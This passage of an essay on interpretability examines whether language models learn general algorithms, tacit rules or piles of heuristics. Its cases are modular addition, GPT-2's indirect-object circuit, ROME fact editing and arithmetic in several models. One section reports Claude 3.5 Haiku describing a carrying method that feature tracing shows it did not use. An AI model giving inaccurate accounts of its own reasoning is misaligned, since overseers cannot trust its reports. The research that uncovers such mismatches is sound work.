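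Internal measurements can therefore reveal a new ability before it appears in behaviour. But Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, so someone using the method as an early warning during a new training run would not know which ones to remove. They add that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

The task was also unusually well suited to this kind of analysis, because mathematicians already had the identities and the network had only one thing to learn. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), other modular operations are harder to analyse exactly, because not all of them have such identities. Eberle and colleagues note that researchers have found different algorithms in other networks trained on modular arithmetic.

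### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, and its training isn't designed around any one of them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

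A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does roughly this:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Others get the same result indirectly: an earlier head has already copied information about "John" to the word after it, and they find it there.
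2. At the last word, "to", four heads pick up this record and alter the queries of the heads in the next step, steering their attention away from "John".
3. The name movers, which also work at the last word, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. For one head at a time, they replaced its output along a particular path with its output for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank. After finding the name movers, they looked for the heads that influenced them, and so on. Their circuit has 26 heads, including some that make the right answer less likely and some that serve as backups.

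The interventions also showed that the heads in step 1 mainly pass on the place where "John" first occurred rather than the name itself, though the model's answers would be the same either way. Changing the recorded place had at least 88% of the effect of disrupting the heads in step 2 altogether, while changing only the name had less than 8%.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. First, they switched off the heads outside it by replacing their activations with averages over similar sentences. They then measured the difference between the two names' scores before the network converts them into probabilities. This difference averaged 3.56 in the full model, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary", and the circuit alone reached 87% of it. The researchers call this measure faithfulness, but it is only what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness.

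Second, if the circuit is complete, removing some of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. This held for random selections and for whole groups of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found selections for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, which is nearly the size of the model's entire preference for the right name. Third, every head in the circuit made a difference, though for some it was as little as 1%.

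To their surprise, removing all the name movers reduced the preference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The account also leaves out most of the MLPs, although the model could not do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

The account did produce a useful prediction. If the model identifies the wrong name because it is repeated, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding an extra "John" instead of an extra "Mary" did not cause a similar increase. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Still, the high scores on the original sentences gave no reason to expect the failure.

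### Later tests of the same circuit

The three steps also predict something that did not happen. If the model crosses out every repeated name, no name is left when both occur twice, yet it still chose correctly in about three quarters of cases. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the 26-head circuit by itself on such sentences:

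| Sentence type | Preference for the right name, full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit outperformed the model it was meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. Isolating this one meant cutting every path into the repeat-detecting heads except the one from the second "John", so these heads could only identify "John" as the repeated name, which in effect gave the circuit the name to avoid. In the full model, one of the heads in step 2 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

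When the researchers looked for new circuits for the altered sentences, they found all the same heads and most of the same connections (92% with two occurrences of "Mary", 85% with three). The circuit's parts therefore carried over to the altered sentences better than the three-step procedure did. The model seems to use these heads more flexibly than the rule of crossing out repeated names would allow, and predictions based on that rule will sometimes be wrong.

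The 87% score is also less reliable than it looks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes, such as cutting individual connections instead of whole heads, or using activations from another sentence instead of averages. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Even with a fixed method, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

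Part of this variation comes from differences in what the circuit has to explain. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The resulting circuit explains why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John". Replacing activations with zeros removes that shared information too, so the circuit would also have to explain why the model wrote a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit has no definite score until researchers specify which of these it is meant to explain.

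In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether known circuits meet three ideal conditions. The circuit and the model should outperform each other equally often, the rest of the model should retain no information about the task once the circuit is removed, and the circuit should have no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that researchers had built into small models by hand passed all three tests, but the indirect-object circuit failed them all. The tests are demanding, and Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits found in trained models are still far from random collections of parts.

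### From these examples to large models

The two studies are good evidence for the first claim of this view, that training can produce general procedures. Nobody programmed the network to add on a circle, or GPT-2 small to track where a repeated name first occurred. The studies are weaker evidence that researchers can recover the procedures behind most of what a large model does. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because a simple algorithm solves it, and they generated all their sentences from 15 templates. Success on tasks chosen this way doesn't show how often researchers would succeed on tasks chosen at random. Nanda and colleagues also warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits.

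Kästner and Crook answer the worry about size by arguing that nobody has to examine billions of weights one by one, because the same patterns recur within a model and a fairly abstract description is often enough. They also expect findings to carry over from one model to another, because systems that perform a complex task efficiently should tend to be organised in similar ways.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation on the indirect-object task. It compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design, which were trained identically to one another except for the random starting point. All six got about 99% or more of the sentences right. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of heads in each model whose activations, when replaced with those from another sentence, usually switch the model to the other sentence's answer. (Such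 a set is much smaller than Wang and colleagues' circuit, which includes the heads that work out the answer.) GPT-2 small needed three heads, and the other models needed two each. With a stricter threshold, even the five identically trained models differed, with some needing two heads and some three, so a list of heads from one model is not a reliable guide to another.

There is more agreement at a coarser level. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports experiments on six models, including the newer LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each, the researchers isolated a limited part of the activations, which they call a core, and reversed the model's choice of name by intervening on it. The cores lie at the second mention of the repeated name and at the last word, where the main steps also happen in Wang and colleagues' account. Removing the core at only one of these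 places usually left much of the ability intact, but removing both reduced performance to near chance.

A how-explanation at this level lets a researcher predict where an intervention will change the answer in a model that nobody has studied head by head. It does not specify how the model gets from one place to the other, so a researcher could not use it to predict what happens when "Mary" occurs twice. A larger audit by He and colleagues has a similar limit. They tested 223 claims about circuits in seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion weights and confirmed 220 of them with statistical guarantees. But it is much easier to establish that two particular heads are enough to carry an answer than to state the algorithm that produces it.

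The Principle of Explanatory Optimism concerns all the algorithms that networks learn in order to generalise, so a few successes like these cannot establish it. Failures would be hard to interpret, since a supporter could say that the model was using heuristics in that case, or that nobody had yet invented the right concepts. The principle would be easier to test if researchers chose behaviours before knowing whether a simple algorithm fits them, and then reported how often they found one that predicts the model's answers to new kinds of sentence.

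## The view that models have tacit knowledge of rules

On this second view, a rule might guide a network even though no part of the network explicitly represents it. This claim is weaker than the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, because the structures that guide a model need not form an algorithm that people can understand. But it is stronger than the claim that the model's answers happen to fit a rule. The view grew out of a dispute about the much smaller neural networks of the 1980s.

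### Fitting a rule and following it

In 1989 the psychologists Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland described a network they had trained to pronounce English words. It could also pronounce some made-up words, although nobody had given it spelling rules. Seidenberg and McClelland held that systems of rules do not capture English spelling well. Their network raises the question of whether it knew rules or only behaved as if it did.

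Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thinking requires symbols. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they explained this by saying that the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different order. A symbolic computer program works this way, because a symbol stays the same wherever it occurs. A neural network could have one of the two abilities without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a network guaranteed to have both would just be another way of running a symbolic program. Paul Smolensky replied that symbols and rules describe a network only approximately, and that the exact laws concern the numbers passing between its units.

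Linguists faced a similar problem in explaining how people speak. Noam Chomsky explained speech by rules of grammar that speakers know but usually cannot state. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker follows, since different sets of rules can describe the same speech equally well. If speakers can quote a rule, we have some reason to think that it guides them, but otherwise we need another reason to favour one set over the others.

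The philosopher Gareth Evans answered with an imaginary language of ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately, while another gives the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, but they suggest different things about how the speaker's brain produces that understanding. If a single state underlies the speaker's grasp of a name, damage to that state should affect all ten sentences that contain the name, whereas if the speaker has learned the sentences one by one, damage to what was learned for one sentence should affect only that sentence.

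### Davies's three constraints

Martin Davies applied this idea to neural networks in 1990. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) adapts Davies's account to language models and argues that they can meet its conditions, although Davies thought most networks could not.

Tacit knowledge, as Davies defines it, lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program has explicit knowledge if it answers "Paris" by looking up the statement "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers match the rule, however it produces them. In Budding's example, a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to a rule about pointy and floppy ears, and also to one about slitted and round pupils. Testing the network on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would show which rule fits its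 answers, but not how it produces them.

Budding explains Davies's three constraints with an imaginary network that can output only "Paris" or "Berlin". It always completes openings such as "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with the right city.

The first constraint, semantic description, requires that the inputs and outputs represent something. These do, and they fall into groups by meaning. All the openings about the Eiffel Tower depend on one fact, however they are worded, and all those about the Brandenburg Gate depend on another.

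Causal systematicity, the main constraint, requires the network's internal processing to follow the same grouping. For each group of answers, the network must contain what Davies calls "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor". The network meets this constraint if one internal structure produces "Paris" for every Eiffel Tower opening and another produces "Berlin" for every Brandenburg Gate opening, but not if it has memorised each opening separately.

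The third constraint, syntactic structure (in a sense unrelated to grammar), is that the inputs in a group share a physical property that makes the network process them in the same way. For example, one unit might become active whenever the opening mentions the Eiffel Tower, and so engage the common factor.

An intervention can tell these arrangements apart even when all the original answers are the same. Suppose a researcher changes whatever state leads from "The Eiffel Tower is located in" to "Paris", so that the network now answers "Berlin". The effect on other openings depends on what that state was:

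| Opening | Common factor for the Eiffel Tower | Memorised pairs | Common factor for all Paris sights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to | Berlin | Paris | Berlin |
| The Sacré-Coeur is located in the city of | Paris | Paris | Berlin |

Davies's reply to Quine is that rules that fit the answers equally well can still imply different causes, and experiments can find the actual causes. The last column also shows that a network is systematic only relative to a particular pattern. A network with one factor for all Paris sights also has a common factor, but that factor covers a broader group than the openings about the Eiffel Tower.

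Neither Davies nor Budding requires the common factor to have a meaning that people can name. A model could therefore have tacit knowledge of a rule even if people could not understand the structure responsible for it. A common factor would be part of a how-explanation, but not a full list of the model's steps.

### Is being close together enough?

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations meet the third constraint. These networks represent each item as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with context. "Coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that they engage the same process. Davies concluded that the network has no common factor and no tacit knowledge.

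In *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, Schröder (1998) objected that this criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. That is odd because a distributed network may handle new inputs correctly, while a look-up table cannot. Schröder proposed redefining causal systematicity.

Budding relaxes the third constraint instead. Language models represent words as vectors, called embeddings, and words with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Budding requires only that inputs with similar meanings fall in nearby regions, because the network can then detect the similarity and process them by a shared mechanism.

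Some prompts meet Davies's stricter condition. Attention never brings in information from later words, so the vector at "Tower" is identical at every layer in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction of". The vector differs when the earlier words differ, as in "To see the Eiffel Tower", so Budding needs the weaker condition for such prompts.

But two nearby vectors don't always lead to the same process, because that depends on the weights that come after them. Suppose a neuron becomes active only when its input exceeds 0.5. Two prompts with very close vectors could give it 0.49 and 0.51, and only the second would activate it. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous monuments in European capitals, so their vectors may well be close too, but the network must give different answers when asked which city each is in. An embedding layer doesn't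 prevent memorisation either. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied had one throughout its training, including the early period when it had only memorised its training pairs.

Closeness therefore makes a common factor more likely but does not guarantee one. Budding is fairly cautious here, saying that closeness "guides the network towards similar processing pathways" and that it is hard to confirm that the pathways are identical. Budding cites experiments in which researchers change a fact inside a model as evidence that the pathways are shared.

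### Rewriting the location of the Eiffel Tower

Kevin Meng and colleagues reported the main experiments in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, disturbs the activations so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original values a few at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. They found that MLPs in the middle layers were important at the last token of the fact's subject.

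Meng and colleagues then tried to change the fact at that place with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that receives a vector called a key and returns a vector called a value. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the key $k_*$ that enters $W$ at "Tower".
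2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the output of $W$.
3. Change $W$ so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$.

The simplest change that does this is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

Adding $\Delta$ to $W$ gives $(W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\Delta k = \frac{k_*^{\top}k}{k_*^{\top}k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

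The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. If $k_*$ is (1, 0), a paraphrase with the key (0.9, 0.1) receives 90% of the change, and a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate with the key (0.1, 0.9) receives 10%. ROME uses a refined formula that accounts for how keys for many other subjects vary.

The researchers tested ROME on 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J, the models that Geva and colleagues also studied. They measured generalisation (whether the new answer also appears for paraphrases) and specificity (whether answers about other subjects stay the same). A perfect common factor would score 100% on both. ROME fell short, but Budding describes its generalisation as high and its specificity as relatively high. When the researchers instead trained GPT-J further on a new fact, it always gave the new answer but got nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects wrong. The other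 methods they tried either failed to generalise to paraphrases or gave the new answer for unrelated subjects.

The location of the edit also mattered. ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, and generalisation was highest at layer 18. Edits to attention in late layers made the model repeat the new statement without generalising from it, which is closer to the pattern for memorised pairs. After one edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

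### Finding a common factor or inserting one

Budding takes these results as preliminary evidence that the edited MLPs act as common factors. But the edit may have inserted a common factor where there was none before. ROME chooses $v_*$ because it produces the new answer, and the formula applies most of the change to any key close to $k_*$. Paraphrases with similar keys will therefore tend to give "Rome", whether or not the original "Paris" came from the same matrix.

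It also doesn't help to say that the matrix works as a memory with keys and values, because that description would fit even a matrix of random weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different kind of language model, notes that one can describe any linear transformation this way.

Peter Hase and colleagues found evidence for this worry in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They repeated Meng's experiments and found that edits in other layers could work about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. Meng and colleagues had found that edits succeed in roughly the region that causal tracing picks out on average, but Hase and colleagues could not use the trace for a particular fact to identify the best layer to edit.

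Budding accepts that causal tracing may not reliably find common factors, and suggests that a factor could be spread over several layers that do similar work. This could explain why several places are suitable for editing. But another possible explanation is that a later layer can override what earlier layers have contributed, and a successful edit is compatible with both. Evans's thought about damage suggests a better test, which is to remove the supposed factor without putting a new answer in its place, and check whether the model loses "Paris" for all Eiffel Tower prompts but keeps it for the Sacré-Coeur.

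People can edit a model without locating the fact they want to change. *CounterMoral* (2026) skipped causal tracing and applied ROME to moral judgments in GPT-2 XL at a layer preset by a software package. An edit may also differ in form from anything the model learned in training. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), ROME's changes have a distinctive mathematical form from which researchers can identify the edited layer, and they can use the altered weights to identify which relation the edit concerned.

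The newer studies also test generalisation with tasks harder than paraphrases. *MedKIT* (2026) compared several ways of giving a model new knowledge, using tasks increasingly remote from the original wording. With the correct evidence in the prompt, models improved by about 20 to 50 percentage points on every type of task, so the tasks were not simply too hard for them. Some editing methods did well on the updated fact itself but had limited effect beyond its original wording. One method improved performance by 14 points on questions about related facts, but barely changed it on tasks that required combining facts (−1 point) or applying them (−2 points). Changes spread across the whole model tended to generalise better than local edits.

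Given these results, the sentence about walking past the Brandenburg Gate is weaker evidence that the model can use the Eiffel Tower's new location in reasoning. A vector that made every word connected with Berlin more likely would produce that sentence even if the model could not. Asking the model whether the Eiffel Tower is now in the same country as the Louvre would be more informative.

Evidence on specificity is more encouraging. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) edited models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right, and found no observable loss on six general benchmarks. But such benchmarks would probably miss small changes elsewhere, such as where the model places the Sacré-Coeur.

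Poor results on tasks that combine facts don't refute Budding's view, because tacit knowledge was never supposed to be as widely usable as belief. Evans and Davies both noted that people use tacit knowledge mainly for particular purposes, such as forming sentences, whereas they can use a belief in all sorts of reasoning. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge deserves the name "knowledge". If edits mostly change how a model completes sentences about one subject, they insert something more like tacit knowledge than belief. It is still uncertain whether the facts a model learns in training are equally limited.

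### What counts as a good intervention

Budding's November 2025 dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, develops criteria for such experiments from Woodward's account of causation. On that account, intervening on a state shows that the state causes an output only if any effect of the intervention on the output runs through that state. An edit could fail this condition by making the model more likely to output "Rome" without acting through anything that represents where the Eiffel Tower is. Budding applies the criteria to two intervention methods and concludes that there is convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one identifies tacit knowledge.

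The dissertation also uses a test from the philosopher Rosa Cao for whether a pattern of activity is a representation that explains something. Researchers must be able to pick out the pattern and recognise it on other occasions. They must also be able to manipulate it, with effects that fit the role they think it plays. A pattern that occurs whenever a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower passes the first part. It passes the second only if changing it alters what the model writes about the tower and does not affect its answers about other sights.

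*What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) explains why the second part matters. Scientists use "representation" for a person's thoughts, for activity that varies with something of interest, for anything that does the job of standing for something, and for a scheme that maps information onto physical states. Activity that varies with the Eiffel Tower may do no job in the network. In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), Cao did not object to scientists using the word loosely, but did object to "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't". The philosopher Edouard Machery replied that neuroscientists do distinguish these uses.

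Hase's finding is a problem for anyone who uses this test to find the one place where a model stores a fact, because several places may pass. Cao can accept that result. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, class Cao with philosophers who think that both what counts as a representation and what it represents depend partly on researchers' purposes. Davies asks whether the system really contains a common factor, and the answer depends less on those purposes. Even if a model passes Cao's test for the purpose of editing facts, we may not know whether it passed Davies's before the edit.

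### Single facts and general rules

Even a clear success with the Eiffel Tower would establish only a narrow kind of rule. A network with one common factor for each monument generalises across ways of asking about the Eiffel Tower, but it still needs a separate entry for the Brandenburg Gate. It is a look-up table whose entries are facts instead of sentences. On Davies's definition, this is enough for tacit knowledge relative to the pattern of answers about one monument. But Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, which a list of facts does not provide.

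The modular-addition network is a better example of tacit knowledge of a general rule. It uses the same structure for every sum, although no part of it contains the statement "add the two numbers and wrap around at 113".

Subject-verb agreement would be a fairer test for a language model than the location of a monument. Researchers would have to change one internal state and check whether the verb changes after all kinds of plural subject, from "The keys to the cabinet" to "Alice and Bob". A model might have one common factor for some sentence structures and another for the rest, given the partial similarity that Finlayson and colleagues found. On Davies's account, it would then have tacit knowledge of several narrower rules, even if its answers fitted the single rule in a grammar book.

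## The view that many partial heuristics do the work, tested on addition

A language model could get most answers right without any general procedure. It would need many narrow rules that each make some answers more likely and that together usually give the right answer the most support. Supporters of this view can accept that people could understand each rule, but they deny that the rules together amount to the kind of procedure found in a textbook.

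Addition is a good test case because we know a general procedure for it. Schoolchildren learn to add column by column from the right, carrying a 1 when a column comes to ten or more, and the same steps work for numbers of any length. The circular method in the small modular-addition network is also general, but that network learned nothing else. Three studies have looked for a general procedure in models trained on ordinary text, and their conclusions seem to disagree.

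### Many rules, one answer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems in all four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =". These models read each number up to some limit as a single token, and the researchers stayed below that limit. For Llama3-8B, their main example, the numbers and answers could range from 0 to 1,000.

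They first looked for the circuit by replacing the activations of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation sign to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. The circuit alone achieved 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

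Nikankin and colleagues then examined single neurons in these MLPs. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, which can raise the scores of particular tokens. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to perform well. One of them is active when the answer to a subtraction problem lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule of this kind.

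None of these rules can answer a problem alone. To see how they could do so together, suppose that four rules apply to 226 − 68 and that each adds one point to every number that fits it. The first is the real rule just mentioned, and the other three are made up for illustration:

| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | 140 to 160 | Even | Ends in 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
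| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The right answer, 158, has the highest score. Removing the rule for even numbers wouldn't change that, but removing the rule for 140 to 160 would leave 158 tied with 168.

The real models behaved similarly when the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. In another experiment, they worked out which rules should apply to a problem from its numbers alone, then switched off neurons for several of those rules at once. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Accuracy fell much less when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen important neurons.

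Pythia's developers also published versions of the model from different stages of training, and the researchers found no sign in these that the rules had replaced an earlier method. The rules accumulated gradually from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, and accuracy depended on them at every stage. This fits how the learning algorithm works, since a narrow rule that improves some predictions reduces the loss at once, even if a better method exists.

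### Adding by turning

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They started from the vectors that represent numbers. According to their account, the vector for a number $a$ depends on $a$ itself, which gives a position on a line, and on its position on four circles:

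$$\text{vector}(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Here $C$ is a matrix that the researchers fitted to the activations, and $T$ is how far one has to count to go once around a circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. To add two numbers, the model turns by the first and then by the second, as the modular-addition network does. For 36 + 59, the positions as fractions of a full circle are:

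| $T$ | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | 95 or 195 |

The circle for $T=100$ and the line would be enough if the network were perfectly precise. But 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a small error could make the network mistake one for the other. The two numbers are 36° apart on the circle for $T=10$ and on opposite sides of the circle for $T=2$. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because circles make addition more accurate than a line alone.

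To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave a model a sum with a different first number, then inserted the fitted helix for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the full original vector. Inserting a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and inserting a polynomial raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the vector did about as much harm as removing the whole vector.

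They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14–18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19–27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. Just 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of its original performance.

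Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the most important step in the account, the computation that adds the angles. They expect the MLPs in layers 14–18 to do this with trigonometric identities. They also say that turning may be only one of several methods these models use. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. The helix also captured numbers less well than the statistical summary in three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

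### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a commercial chatbot model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to approximate the model's MLPs using 30 million "features", which are active less often than neurons and are easier to label. They traced which features influence which on a given prompt, then tested this account by intervening on the original model, for example by swapping "Texas" for "California".

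The researchers found two main paths for 36 + 59. On the first, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates one for sums ending in 5. They compare this step to looking up an entry in a memorised table.

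The model then combines the results of these paths, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest, 85, is seven away. If the estimate is never off by more than 4, the estimate and the last digit together always determine the correct sum.

This method has no separate step for carrying. Column addition needs a carry for 35 + 55 but not for 35 + 54. With this method, an estimate of 91 is close enough to get both sums right, because the closest number to 91 that ends in 9 is 89, and the closest that ends in 0 is 90.

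Experiments by Anthropic's researchers support the division into two paths. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the estimate of the size remained and the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would have given, so it did not simply use the remaining digit twice.

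The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active immediately before "1995" in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model gave 1998. In Davies's terms, the feature looks like a common factor for a group of additions that occur in very different texts.

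### The model's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model in a chat to add 36 and 59, and then asked how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced how the model produced "95" in this chat, they found the same features as before.

The reply is a good explanation of why 95 is correct, but it is mostly wrong as a how-explanation. The model does use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The reply then describes carrying and adding the tens, but the researchers found that the model estimates the whole sum instead. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, which mostly describes the school method. Its own way of adding, which the training text doesn't describe,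 developed because it led to correct predictions.

This is one example, and the evidence against the reply is incomplete. The researchers' method captures only part of the computation and gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so they could have missed a carrying step. But the example shows that a fluent and correct explanation of a sum, given after the answer, is poor evidence of how a model calculated it. The example does not cover steps written out before the answer.

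### How far the studies conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats the question as a dispute between two camps. It counts Kantamneni and Tegmark's work as evidence for an algorithm and the "bag of heuristics" as the opposing view. But the three studies differ in what they looked at:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
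| Problems | Four operations, with answers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | Mainly sums of numbers up to 99 | Sums of numbers up to 99, and additions in other texts |
| Parts described | Neurons | Vectors for numbers, then heads and neurons | Features |
| Proposed method | Many rules that add to the scores | Turning on several circles | An estimate combined with a last digit |

Much of the conflict disappears if the two accounts describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that reads the circle for $T=10$ could be active whenever the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about last digits, Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as part of the step that reads the helix, and both would be right. The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same function as the circle for $T=10$, while the line and the circle for $T=100$ could supply an estimate of the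 sum's size.

GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so a method that works up to 99 may not extend to 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues also found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation. The operations could still share a representation of numbers that different neurons use for different purposes. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) argues for a shared numerical frame across operations.

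Researchers still disagree about how the model gets from the two numbers to their sum. It may use the identities for adding angles, which would give it one general operation for every pair of numbers, or it may have learned each pair of last digits separately, using features like the one for 6 + 9. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. The available evidence therefore favours separately learned digit pairs, but it comes from a different model than GPT-J.

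Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) replaced the activations for one number in a sum with those from another sum. Doing this in the early to middle layers made the original answer less likely. Both accounts would predict this, since in both, later layers work on information that has already moved to the last position. The paper concludes that a unified understanding of how these models do arithmetic "remains open".

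### Are combined heuristics an algorithm?

In a broad sense, the combined heuristics are an algorithm. The rules and the points they add are fixed once training ends, and someone with enough patience could write them all down and apply them to a problem. Nikankin and colleagues use the word more narrowly, contrasting heuristics with "robust" algorithms such as column addition, which work for every number. What people could do with a description of the combined heuristics matters more than whether to call them an algorithm.

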